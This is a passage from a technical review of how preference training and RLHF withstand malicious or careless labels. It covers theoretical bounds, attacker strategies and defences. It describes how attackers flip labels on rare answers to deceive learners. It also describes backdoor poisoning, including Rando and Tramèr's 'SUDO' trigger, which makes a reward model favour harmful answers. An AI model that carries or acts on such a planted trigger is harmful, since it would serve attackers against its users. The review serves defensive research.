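He and colleagues prove that every algorithm faces this choice against a strong adversary. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most $R$ on every problem with clean data, then once the corruption budget reaches the order of $R/d$, some attack on some problem makes its expected regret proportional to $T$, the number of rounds. The average loss per round then doesn't shrink, however long training runs. The theorem extends a result for two options in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* by Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020).

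The proof is another two-worlds argument. Suppose, for example, that there are 11 options and a million rounds, and the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 11,000 on clean data. In the clean world, one option yields a reward of 1/4 and the other ten yield 1/8. Each round spent on one of those ten adds 1/8 to the regret, so the algorithm can spend at most 88,000 rounds on them on average. At least one of the ten is therefore tried at most 8,800 times on average, and there is at least an even chance that the algorithm tries it fewer than 17,600 times.

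In the attacked world, that neglected option has the highest reward, 3/8. Whenever the algorithm tries it, the attacker lowers the reward to 1/8, which uses 1/4 of a unit of budget. Even 17,600 tries use only 4,400 units. The algorithm receives exactly the same feedback as in the clean world, so it makes the same choices and picks worse options in almost all of the million rounds. Its regret is then at least 122,800, about eleven times the maximum it guarantees on clean data.

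The attacker has to corrupt feedback only when the algorithm tries the hidden best option. An algorithm that rarely tries options that look poor is efficient on clean data, but this also means that little corruption is needed to deceive it. In an extreme case that Wang and colleagues point out, one option is clearly better than the rest. Good algorithms then have regret on clean data that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and a corruption budget that grows equally slowly is enough to ruin them.

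### Choosing a tolerance threshold

He and colleagues also give a method that reaches the limit in their theorem. The trainer picks a tolerance threshold, $\bar C$, as a guess at the largest budget the attacker might have. If the true budget is no larger than $\bar C$, regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{T} + d\bar C$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the true budget is larger, the method guarantees nothing.

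The method gives less weight to observations about options the learner is still uncertain about. A higher threshold lowers the weights, which are set so that $\bar C$ units of corruption can shift the estimates by no more than ordinary noise does. Honest observations about unfamiliar options also lose weight, so the protection slows learning. A cleverer method couldn't avoid this slowdown, because by the theorem any algorithm that still performs well after $C$ units of corruption must have regret of at least order $dC$ on some problem with clean data.

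Di and colleagues extend the threshold to comparisons, with both terms divided by $\kappa$. They rely on He and colleagues for the impossibility result and do not prove it for comparisons. The same reasoning applies, though, because a strong adversary can hide the best answer by flipping some of its wins, as in Di and colleagues' lower bound.

The table applies the formula to a million comparisons, ignoring constants, logarithms and $\kappa$. The last column gives the number of features at which the guarantee becomes empty, assuming a round can lose at most one unit of reward.

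| Bad labels insured against | Share of all labels | Guaranteed regret | Empty once $d$ reaches about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1{,}000d$ | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $2{,}000d$ | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1% | $11{,}000d$ | 91 |
| 50,000 | 5% | $51{,}000d$ | 20 |

The first two rows differ only by a factor of two, which is too small to matter at this level of precision. An algorithm that is optimal on clean data can therefore be protected against about 1,000 bad labels, or 0.1%, without meaningfully raising its guaranteed regret, but not against many more. Protecting against 10,000 raises the guaranteed regret about elevenfold, even if nobody attacks. With ten features, the guaranteed average loss per round rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

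A trainer who knew the budget would accept a weaker guarantee only when there was an attack. The guarantee would be $1{,}000d$ with no bad labels and $11{,}000d$ with 10,000. A trainer who doesn't know the budget has to accept $11{,}000d$ in both cases or risk having no protection against an attack.

These figures are rough. In the example with 11 options, $R/d$ is 1,000 but the attack required up to 4,400, and the logarithms in the upper bound could easily multiply the regret several times. The threshold's growth rate is more reliable. An algorithm tuned for clean data is protected against about $\sqrt{T}$ malicious labels, which is 1% of 10,000 comparisons, 0.1% of a million and 0.01% of 100 million. If attackers supply a steady 0.2% of labels, they pass the threshold after about 250,000 comparisons. A developer who keeps scaling up such an algorithm will therefore eventually lose the protection,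 even if the attackers' share stays the same.

Some guarantees weaken gradually instead of failing at a threshold, but they have the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues show that if regret is at most of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$, where $T$ is the length of the run and $C$ is the number of bad labels, then $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. With the best clean performance, $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the corruption term is at least $C^2$, so 100 bad labels add 10,000 to the guaranteed regret and 1,000 add a million, which equals the length of the whole run. If the trainer accepts $\alpha = \tfrac34$, the clean term $T^\alpha$ rises from 1,000 to about 32,000, but the guarantee can remain meaningful up to about 32,000 bad labels.

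### Fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset, not knowing how much feedback is malicious can do more harm, because the learner can't try a neglected option again. Zhang and colleagues consider learners whose suboptimality gap shrinks to zero as a clean dataset grows, which is normally a minimum requirement for a learning method. They show that for every such learner and every contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ up to one half, some problem and attack leave a gap of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4.

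Their example has two actions, which we can think of as two kinds of answer. A share $p$ of the records concern a rare answer and the rest concern a common one. The common answer has an average reward of 1/2. The rare answer's observed average is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2p}.$$

If the data are clean, the rare answer is better. But the same records could arise if the rare answer's true average is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2p}$ and an attacker has changed $\varepsilon N$ of its rewards from 0 to 1. A learner whose error vanishes on clean data has to choose the rare answer because the records may be clean, and it loses $\varepsilon/(2p)$ if the attacker has changed them.

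An attacker who can change 1% of a million records can change 10,000 of them. If the rare answer has 100,000 records and an observed average of 0.55, its true average may be 0.45, and the learner loses 0.05. If it has only 10,000 records, the attacker can change them all and make an answer that always fails appear to succeed every time, and the learner loses 1/2. The loss stays at 1/2 for a smaller $\varepsilon$ if the rare answer is correspondingly rarer. With 0.1% contamination, the attacker can cause the same loss if the rare answer has only 1,000 records.

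Knowing the size of a possible attack does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues let the learner know $\varepsilon$ and leave it uncertain only about whether the attack happened. With that knowledge, the learner can accept that its error may not vanish even on clean data. They design a cautious method that subtracts an allowance from each estimate, with a larger allowance when $\varepsilon$ is larger or the relevant data are scarcer. The method does nearly as well as any policy that the data represent well, with a shortfall that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

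In the example with 10,000 records, a sufficiently cautious learner stays with the common answer. It loses nothing if there was an attack and 1/2 if the rare answer was perfect. In preference training, this kind of caution means passing over some excellent answers because few raters have judged them.

### Estimates without margins of error

The cautious method needs $\varepsilon$, but estimating an average from contaminated data does not. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general technique for converting estimators that need a tight bound on the corruption into ones that are about as accurate without it.

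The difficulty is knowing how far to trust the estimate. Suppose answer A wins 55% of the observed votes. If attackers added 1% of the votes, the honest rate is between 54.5% and 55.6%, and A is better. If they added 10%, the honest rate is between 50% and 61.1%, and the two answers may be tied. The trainer's best estimate may be 55% in both cases, but the margin of error that the cautious method subtracts depends on $\varepsilon$.

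*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) constructs valid confidence intervals for contaminated data when $\varepsilon$ is unknown and proves that they must be much longer than if $\varepsilon$ were known. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) works out exactly how much longer they must be for proportions, such as win rates. It also shows that in a random network with some corrupt nodes, good estimates are possible without knowing $\varepsilon$, but intervals that adapt to the unknown $\varepsilon$ are impossible. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) attributes the loss of precision to the fact that contamination can make a bell curve centred on zero look the same as one centred elsewhere.

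### When the attacker has to commit first

Not knowing how much feedback is malicious hurts the learner much less against a weak adversary, who commits to each alteration before seeing the learner's current choice. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ without knowing the amount of corruption $C$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

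The method runs several copies of a learning algorithm, each built for a different corruption budget. Over a million rounds, the budgets might be 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. Each round, the learner picks a copy at random, choosing the first a little over half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth. The attacker can't foresee the pick, so the third copy meets only about an eighth of the corruption and can handle a total of 4,000 if it is built to withstand about 500. The learner also compares the copies' rewards, adjusted for how often each one ran. If a copy built for a smaller budget collects clearly less reward than one built for a larger budget, the smaller budget was too low, so the learner drops that copy and starts again from the next budget up.

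A strong adversary can defeat this method by waiting for the third copy's turns and using 1,000 units there, twice what the copy can withstand. Di and colleagues therefore note that the method does not work in their setting. Hiding which copy produced an answer wouldn't help, because the attack in He and colleagues' proof depends only on seeing which option the learner chose. Wang and colleagues compare the budgets needed to make regret proportional to $T$. Against one of their own algorithms, an attacker who sees the choice first needs a budget of order $\sqrt{T}$, while one who commits before seeing it must corrupt the best option in every round. Over a million rounds, the first attacker needs a budget of roughly 1,000 and the second needs roughly a million.

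The weak-adversary result extends to nonlinear models and yes-or-no feedback. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) applies the same approach to nonlinear reward functions. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies yes-or-no feedback, which is closer to preference labels. Each round, a seller posts a randomly drawn price and observes only whether the buyer accepts. An attacker decides whether to falsify the round before the seller draws the price. If the seller knows $C$, regret is of order $Cd + d^2\log T$. Not knowing $C$ adds $d\log^2 T$.

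The seller loses extra revenue by checking whether its estimate is too low. Earlier false refusals may have led it to underestimate what buyers will pay, so it sometimes tries a price slightly above the current estimate, and some of those trials lose a sale. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that a seller who wants a loss proportional to $C$ with high probability can't avoid a term of order $\log^2 T$, even with only one feature. In a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\log^2 T$ about 190, so the extra loss from not knowing how much feedback is malicious is tiny compared with the elevenfold increase against a strong adversary.

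### When the data cover everything

Good coverage can make up for not knowing $\varepsilon$, even against a strong adversary. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by a number $\xi$, which is small if any combination of features is rare in the data. In the two-answer example, $\xi$ is the share of records on the rarer answer. For single-step tasks, they prove that a method that isn't given $\varepsilon$ or $\xi$ has a suboptimality gap of order $\varepsilon/\xi$ plus a noise term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The method needs a robust estimator that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, like those Jain and colleagues' technique produces.

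The guarantee is useful only if the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ is well below $\xi$, which can't exceed $1/d$ even when the data are perfectly balanced. The trainer can run the method without knowing $\varepsilon$ exactly, but needs some reason to believe that attackers can't overwhelm the least-covered part of the data. Without a figure for $\varepsilon$, the trainer also can't tell how good the resulting policy is.

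Bogunovic and colleagues find a similar exception for feedback that arrives during training. If the options vary randomly enough from round to round, a greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, still gathers evidence about every feature. They prove that under this condition the learner tolerates a strong adversary without knowing $C$. The attack on a neglected option fails because the variation keeps the learner from neglecting any feature. They describe the assumption as stringent, since every feature has to vary enough among the options the learner actually selects.

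### Which case preference training resembles

A one-off preference dataset resembles the two-answer example. The attacker doesn't need to react to the learner's choices, because all the labels exist before training begins. The attacker can make the rare answer look perfect just by marking every record of it as a success, so the exception for weak adversaries gives no protection.

Coverage helps, but it varies within a dataset. Almost every comparison provides information about length or tone, while very few concern the dose of a particular medicine. With 0.1% of labels malicious, the formula $\varepsilon/(2p)$ gives a loss of 0.001 for a kind of answer that appears in half of the records and 0.1 for one that appears in 0.5% of them. A trainer who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can therefore be fairly relaxed about common qualities, but not about rare topics. Policy training adds to the danger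 because it pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, and an attacker would plant a rare answer that wins every comparison it appears in.

A system that keeps collecting feedback is closer to the setting of He and colleagues. Its malicious raters are strong adversaries, so the trade-off around $\sqrt{T}$ applies. In a live product, regret consists of poor answers given to users. If only paid raters see the answers, poor ones harm nobody, and the cost is mainly extra labels. With ten options and a threshold of 10,000, the extra term $d\bar C$ is about 100,000 comparisons, or $100,000 at a dollar per label.

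Such a system can also request new comparisons of a rare answer that scores suspiciously well, and Zhang and colleagues note that their two-answer example no longer holds once the learner can do this. This helps only if the developer requests those comparisons. Each time the developer trains on the labels gathered so far, those labels are a fixed dataset, so an attack on a rare answer works just as it would on a one-off dataset until someone collects more evidence about that answer.

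## The view that the bounds should guide how feedback is collected and weighted

Some theorists treat the bounds as design rules. Shi and colleagues describe theirs as "actionable guidance for RLHF system design". There is a good case for this view, because a developer has to decide how many raters judge each pair, which topics get more labels and how to combine the labels, and every such decision rests on an assumption about bad feedback. A developer who fits a reward model in the usual way, for example, has in effect assumed that the corruption budget $C$ is zero. For feedback that arrives during training, the best methods match the lower bounds in how their regret grows with corruption and with the length of training, so the bounds also describe what a good design can achieve.

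### Where to spend the labelling budget

Shi and colleagues' lower bound implies that extra raters stop helping once the number per pair, $M$, reaches about $K/\omega^2$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons and $\omega$ is the total shift in preference probabilities. If a misleading guideline shifts the probabilities by an average of one percentage point over a million comparisons, $\omega$ is 10,000, and a single rater per pair is enough to reach that point. The same holds in the fuller version of the theorem when $dH$ is 100. The developer would do better to spend the money for extra raters on correcting the guideline or labeling new pairs.

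The results on coverage give a rule for rare topics. In Zhang and colleagues' two-answer example, an attack costs $\varepsilon/(2p)$, where $p$ is the rare answer's share of the records. Turned around, the number of labels that a kind of answer needs is

$$\frac{\text{number of malicious labels}}{2 \times \text{loss the developer will tolerate}}.$$

With 1,000 malicious labels and a tolerated loss of 0.05, the developer needs 10,000 labels on that kind of answer, whether the whole dataset has one million or ten million labels. Labels on other topics don't count towards the 10,000, so a developer who buys labels in proportion to traffic may never get that many on a rare but dangerous topic.

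### What pooling costs

In ordinary preference training, every label counts equally, whoever gave it and whatever it concerns. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this is expensive. Their learner averages all the sources' labels on each comparison and fits the averages by least squares. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the fitted value plus a margin of error. The margin allows for noise but not for bias. On their example, regret is at least of order

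$$\min\{\omega\sqrt{K},\ K\}.$$

Their own method weights the comparisons, and its regret is at most of order $d(\sqrt{K/M} + \omega)$ when the learner knows how its actions affect the environment. Pooling therefore turns a penalty proportional to $\omega$ into one proportional to $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With a million comparisons and $\omega = 32$, the pooled learner's regret is of order 32,000 regardless of the number of raters. The lower bound for all methods falls from order 1,000 with one rater to order 200 with 25.

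The bias $\omega$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{K}$ because a false label moves the estimate most where the learner has little evidence. The bias can shift each estimate by up to $\omega$ times the learner's uncertainty about that comparison. The uncertainty about each new comparison shrinks over time, but the sum still grows like $\sqrt{K}$, so the total damage can reach $\omega\sqrt{K}$. The narrow margin of error makes this worse because the true preferences can fall outside the range the learner considers. The learner then keeps returning to answers that only look good.

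The counterexample is a theorem about one kind of learner on one specially built problem, and Shi and colleagues report no experiments. Language-model training also moves towards answers with high estimated scores, but it doesn't usually add a margin of error to those scores. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly, though the argument about thin evidence is more general.

### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

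The remedy is the weighting that He and colleagues use for numerical rewards, in which an observation counts for less when the learner is uncertain about it. For preference labels, Di and colleagues describe each comparison by $\phi$, the difference between the two answers' features, and keep a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much evidence the learner has in each direction. In each round, the learner

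1. computes the uncertainty of the new comparison, $u = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi}$;
2. gives the comparison the weight $w = \min\{1, \alpha/u\}$;
3. adds $w\,\phi\phi^\top$ to $\Sigma$ and refits the rewards to the weighted labels;
4. picks the next pair of answers by their estimated rewards, with a bonus for pairs whose difference is still uncertain.

With the slope parameter $\kappa$ set to 1 for simplicity, the threshold is $\alpha = \sqrt{d}/C$. Measured in standard errors, one label can move the estimate by at most $w \times u$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. The $C$ false labels together can therefore move it by at most $\alpha C = \sqrt{d}$, about as much as ordinary noise does.

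If there are 25 features, each comparison tests one of them, and the budget is 100 false labels, then $\alpha$ is 0.05. If $\Sigma$ starts at 1 in every direction, the first comparison on a feature has an uncertainty of 1 and a weight of 0.05, so a false label there does a twentieth of the damage it would do in an unweighted fit. The weight rises as evidence builds up and reaches 1 after about 760 comparisons on that feature. Together, those comparisons count as only about 400 at full weight, so the weighting loses nearly half of the early evidence, most of which is honest.

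The same threshold explains why the penalty for corruption is added to the clean-data regret instead of multiplying it. Comparisons with full weight contribute about $d\sqrt{T}$ to regret over $T$ rounds, as with clean data. For a comparison with reduced weight, $u = wu^2/\alpha$. The terms $wu^2$ add up to only about $d$, ignoring logarithms, however long training lasts. The estimate can be wrong by about $\sqrt{d}$ standard errors, so these comparisons contribute about $\sqrt{d} \times d/\alpha = dC$. Di and colleagues list an earlier robust method for numerical rewards with a guarantee of $dC\sqrt{T}$. With ten features, a million rounds and $C = 100$, that guarantee is a million, compared with 11,000 for $d\sqrt{T} + dC$.

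Di and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data against several kinds of attack, and it did better than existing dueling-bandit algorithms. Ni and Lai apply the same weighting to problems where rare bad outcomes matter most. Their learner maximises the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes (a different $\alpha$ from the threshold above). Regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

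$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}.$$

For a developer who cares about the worst 10% of outcomes rather than the overall average, the noise term is about three times as large and the corruption term is ten times as large. The corruption term grows more because an attacker can aim every flip at the worst tenth of outcomes, where an error counts ten times as much, while noise is spread across all outcomes. In Ni and Lai's simulations under four attacks, weighting consistently lowered regret compared with an otherwise similar method without weights. The simulations used sequential decision problems, not language models.

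### Refitting without the labels that fit worst

Trainers with a fixed dataset can instead look for labels that don't fit. Mandal and colleagues use trimmed likelihood, which seeks the rewards that make the best-fitting fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels most probable. Trying every subset would take too long, so their algorithm alternates between two steps. It sets aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels that are least probable under the current rewards, then refits the rewards to the rest. Each round considers all the labels again, including those set aside earlier. The algorithm stops when the fit improves by less than $\varepsilon^2$. Because an attacker may also have altered the answers, it first filters out records with unusual features.

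In the earlier example of 1,000 votes, an attacker who flips 100 of the 731 votes for A cuts the fitted reward difference from 1 to 0.54. A trainer who trims 10% drops 100 of the resulting 369 votes for B, and the fitted difference rises to 0.85. It doesn't return to 1 because the honest votes that the attacker flipped are still missing.

Mandal and colleagues combine the trimmed fit with a cautious choice of policy, and their guarantee depends on coverage:

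- Under uniform coverage, the compared answers differ in every direction of the features. The suboptimality gap is then nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$.
- Under a low relative condition number, the data have to cover only the directions that matter for the target policy. The gap is then of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.
- Under a bounded generalized coverage ratio, the data must also cover the target policy's average features well. The gap is then of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

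"Nearly proportional" omits a factor of $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which the table includes. The table leaves out the other constants, which differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Malicious share of labels | Uniform coverage | Generalized coverage ratio | Relative condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
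| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Cutting the malicious share from 1% to 0.01% lowers the guaranteed gap about fortyfold under uniform coverage, but only threefold in the last column. If these rates are right, a developer with poor coverage gains little from vetting raters and should improve the coverage first. But the rates may be too pessimistic, because they are guarantees for particular methods. Mandal and colleagues attribute the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to a component that gives their algorithm a policy's value but not the direction in which to adjust the rewards. They tested their methods only in preliminary simulations on a large grid world and left language models to future work.

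### Capping the pull of surprising labels

Bukharin and colleagues keep all the labels but let the fit explain some of them away. Their correction term for each label, $\delta_i$, is normally zero, and the trainer estimates it together with the rewards. Each unit of correction carries a penalty $\lambda$. For given rewards, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),\ 0\right\}.$$

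Substituting this into the loss shows that no label's gradient on the scores can exceed $\lambda$. When the reward model already scores A one point above B, setting $\lambda = 0.3$ cuts the gradient of a false label for B from 0.73 to 0.3 and leaves that of an honest label for A at 0.27. The cap also shrinks the gradient of honest labels for B. If 73% of honest votes go to A, the fitted difference settles at about 2.1 instead of 1, so the ranking is right but the reward model is overconfident.

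Their theorem does not show that the corrections help, because it sets the penalty at $1/n$ in a loss averaged over $n$ labels, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the formula above. At that value, every correction is zero, so the guarantee also covers ordinary fitting.

The experiments are better evidence. In three simulated robot-control tasks, with labels generated from the true rewards and then corrupted in three ways, the method beat standard RLHF every time. Bukharin and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model with DPO on dialogue and summarisation, using Claude 3 as the judge. Adding the corrections improved the results both when they flipped labels at random and when they left the data alone. They take the improvement on unaltered data as a sign that the original datasets contain a small share of corrupted labels, although the cap may just be useful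 when honest raters disagree. Random flips are also much easier to withstand than flips chosen by an attacker.

### Removing the most dangerous pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with label flips chosen by an attacker. In the example above, an honest label pulls with 0.27 in one direction and a false one with 0.73 in the other, so a flip changes the pull by 1. The change is 1 whatever the difference in scores. With fixed features, the harm a flip could do therefore depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. The paper's defence is to calculate this potential harm for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false, and remove the $K$ pairs where it is highest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

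The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The preference data were real, but the policy was a simple model on top of fixed text embeddings with 384 features, not a fine-tuned language model. Attackers flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, which the paper presents as a severe stress test. The table shows the divergence of each trained policy from one trained on clean data, and lower figures are better.

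| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | Remove 48,000 pairs | Reduce their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| The 48,000 most harmful pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

The large gain in the last row is against an attacker who picks exactly the pairs that the defence removes. A cleverer attacker chose flips that together pushed the policy towards a chosen target. Against that attack, removal alone left the policy's parameters slightly further from the clean ones than standard DPO did (32.3 compared with 30.7). Removal helped only when combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. These figures measure distance from the clean policy, not the quality of the answers.

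### Building the error into the loss

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that each observed preference probability may be wrong by up to $\rho$, and they train the model to minimise the worst-case loss. For a pair of answers whose implied reward difference is $\Delta$, the worst case adds exactly $\rho|\Delta|$ to the ordinary loss, because the losses for the two possible labels differ by $|\Delta|$. The trainer can therefore use a simple penalty instead of searching over attacks.

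When raters compare a single pair many times and $\rho = 5\%$, the penalty makes the model learn a win rate of 55% from an observed rate of 60%, and treat any observed rate between 45% and 55% as a tie. This is the same unsettled range as in the two-worlds calculation for a 5% flipping attack.

The weakness is that $\rho$ applies to every comparison separately. An attacker who controls 1% of all labels can flip 20% of the labels on a topic that makes up 5% of the data, so $\rho$ has to be 20% to cover that topic. The penalty would then erase honest majorities of up to 70% on every other topic. Li and colleagues prove the formula. They also show that a training method converges to an approximate stationary point, but only for fixed features and a finite set of answers.

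### Assuming a level of corruption, and keeping honest minorities

All these defences need a value that the trainer doesn't have, whether $C$, $\varepsilon$, $K$, $\rho$ or $\lambda$. Theorists can answer that the standard method also assumes a value, which is zero. For uncertainty weighting, Shi and colleagues suggest a better default, $\omega = \sqrt{K/M}$, which leaves the order of the guarantee unchanged, much like the tolerance threshold near $\sqrt{T}$. But this covers only small attacks, and for larger ones the trainer has to guess.

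The harm from overestimating corruption is clearest for trimming. In the Reddit experiment, removing 48,000 pairs from clean data produced a divergence of 0.018, nearly half of what 48,000 random flips caused under standard DPO. Across three datasets, the versions with the extra penalty beat standard DPO when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could distort the policy more than the attack did.

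Trimmed likelihood also discards honest minority opinions. Suppose there is no attack, and 731 honest raters prefer A while 269 prefer B. A trainer who trims 10% drops 100 honest votes for B, and the fitted difference rises from 1 to 1.46. If the minority makes up a tenth of the raters, the same trimming can remove it entirely. Trimming can even help an attacker who already has a majority on a topic. If the attacker flips 250 of the votes for A, B leads by 519 to 481, almost a tie. A trainer who trims 25% then drops 250 honest votes for A, which leaves B ahead by 519 to 231. This is one reason trimming can't replace coverage. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for uniform coverage requires a coverage figure at least five times $\varepsilon$.

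The objection doesn't apply equally to every defence. Ni and Lai fix each comparison's weight before the label arrives, so a rater who disagrees with the majority counts as much as one who agrees. Removing the most dangerous pairs also favours neither answer, although it can discard much honest data. When the attackers flipped labels at random, about 70% of the removed pairs had honest labels.

Neutral weights limit the damage from false labels, but the trainer still needs outside evidence, such as trusted data or audits, to tell whether a dissenting group is malicious. The theory also offers little help with honest disagreement. Because it measures every source against a single ideal preference, raters with different but legitimate tastes use up the budget $\omega$ just as attackers do. Shi and colleagues leave the case of several legitimate objectives to future work.

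## The view that worst-case models are too pessimistic

The theorems assume an attacker who knows which option is best and how honest raters vote. A real malicious rater may see only one pair of options at a time and none of the other labels. If attacks this precise hardly ever happen, guarding against them slows learning and discards honest labels for little benefit.

The damage an attacker does depends a good deal on which labels they flip. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, the 48,000 most harmful flips moved the policy almost four times as far as 48,000 random ones. Finding the harmful flips is also harder with preference labels than with numerical rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a label-flipping attacker can only use pairs already in the dataset, and that a flip's effect on the trained policy is indirect and hard to predict.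 These difficulties don't rule out the attack, though, and the paper is about how to choose flips efficiently.

### Random mistakes leave no floor

This view is strongest if most wrong labels are merely careless. Suppose that raters report the opposite of their verdict with probability $\eta$, whichever answer they favour and whatever the topic. If they really prefer A with probability $p$, the observed win rate is

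$$(1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = (1-2\eta)p + \eta.$$

A trainer who knows the flip rate $\eta$ can recover the true rate from the observed rate by subtracting $\eta$ and dividing by $1-2\eta$. If $\eta$ is 25%, a true rate of 70% shows up as 60%, and the correction restores it to 70%. The flip rate is 25% when half the raters click at random, since a random click is wrong half the time.

The division also doubles the sampling noise in this example, so the trainer needs four times as many labels to offset it. In general the trainer needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.2 times at a flip rate of 5% and 25 times at 40%. But when attackers choose which labels to flip, some error remains at any of these rates, however many labels the trainer collects.

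Even a trainer who doesn't know the flip rate $\eta$ will rank the pair correctly, given enough labels. Random flips pull every win rate towards one half, but none crosses it as long as $\eta$ is below 50%. Only the size of the preference remains uncertain, because an observed 60% could be a true 60% with no mistakes or a true 70% with $\eta$ at 25%. At that flip rate, a true reward difference of 1 appears to be 0.47. The penalty for drifting from the starting model then has more influence than the trainer intended, and the policy improves less than it could.

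Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built the inversion into the DPO loss. If $L$ is the ordinary loss for a label as recorded and $L'$ is the loss for the opposite label, their method minimises

$$\frac{(1-\eta)L - \eta L'}{1-2\eta}.$$

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. For policies that are linear in known features, and with good coverage, the suboptimality gap provably shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

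They tested the method on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 preference pairs after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. Ordinary DPO ended with an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. The task was fairly easy because they kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive than the other.

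### Why the correction fails against targeted flips

The inversion depends on $\eta$ being the same for every comparison, and attackers have no reason to keep it uniform. Suppose they flip 5% of all labels, all in a topic that makes up a tenth of the data. They can then flip up to half the labels in that topic. If honest raters prefer A to B by 70 to 30 and attackers switch 30 of every 100 votes from A to B, A's observed rate drops to 40%. A trainer who assumes random flips at 5% then computes a corrected rate of 38.9%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 40%. The correction moves every rate away from one half, so when attackers have reversed a majority, it makes the false majority larger.

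The same problem appears in the gradients. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their correction adds $\eta/(1-2\eta)$ to the weight of every label. At $\eta = 25\%$, a false label that contradicts a one-point lead has a weight of 1.23 instead of 0.73. This does no harm on average when flips are random, because honest labels are in the majority everywhere and gain the same extra weight. On a topic where most labels are false, the extra weight goes mainly to the attackers' labels. Bukharin and colleagues' method does the opposite by capping the weight of surprising labels, so a trainer can't simply combine the two methods to protect against both careless and malicious raters.

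In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested the corrected loss against a targeted attack. They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, after adding a trigger phrase to some prompts and swapping the better and worse answers to those prompts. When the phrase appeared, the quality of the model's answers fell by an average of 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with the correction.

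Honest mistakes aren't uniform either, since raters make more of them on difficult questions. If A truly beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but raters flip a quarter of their labels on the first pair and none on the second, the observed rates are 65% and 70%, so B looks better than A. A trainer can correct for this by measuring the error rate separately for each kind of question, which requires some labels whose accuracy is known.

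Hostile labels set a minimum error in the estimated win rate even if careless labels far outnumber them, as may well be the case, and the careless labels raise that minimum. If attackers can flip 1% of the labels and everyone else is accurate, they can make any true win rate between 49% and 51% look like a tie. If honest raters also flip a fifth of their labels at random, a true rate of 51.7% shows up as 51%, which the same attackers can turn into a tie. The range of true rates they can disguise this way grows to between 48.3% and 51.7%.

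### The attack that RLHF resisted

The best-known experiment in favour of this view comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred. The aim was to let anyone who typed the word make the finished model answer any harmful request.

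Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When the trigger was present, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the safe answer higher fell from 73% to about 43%. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack.

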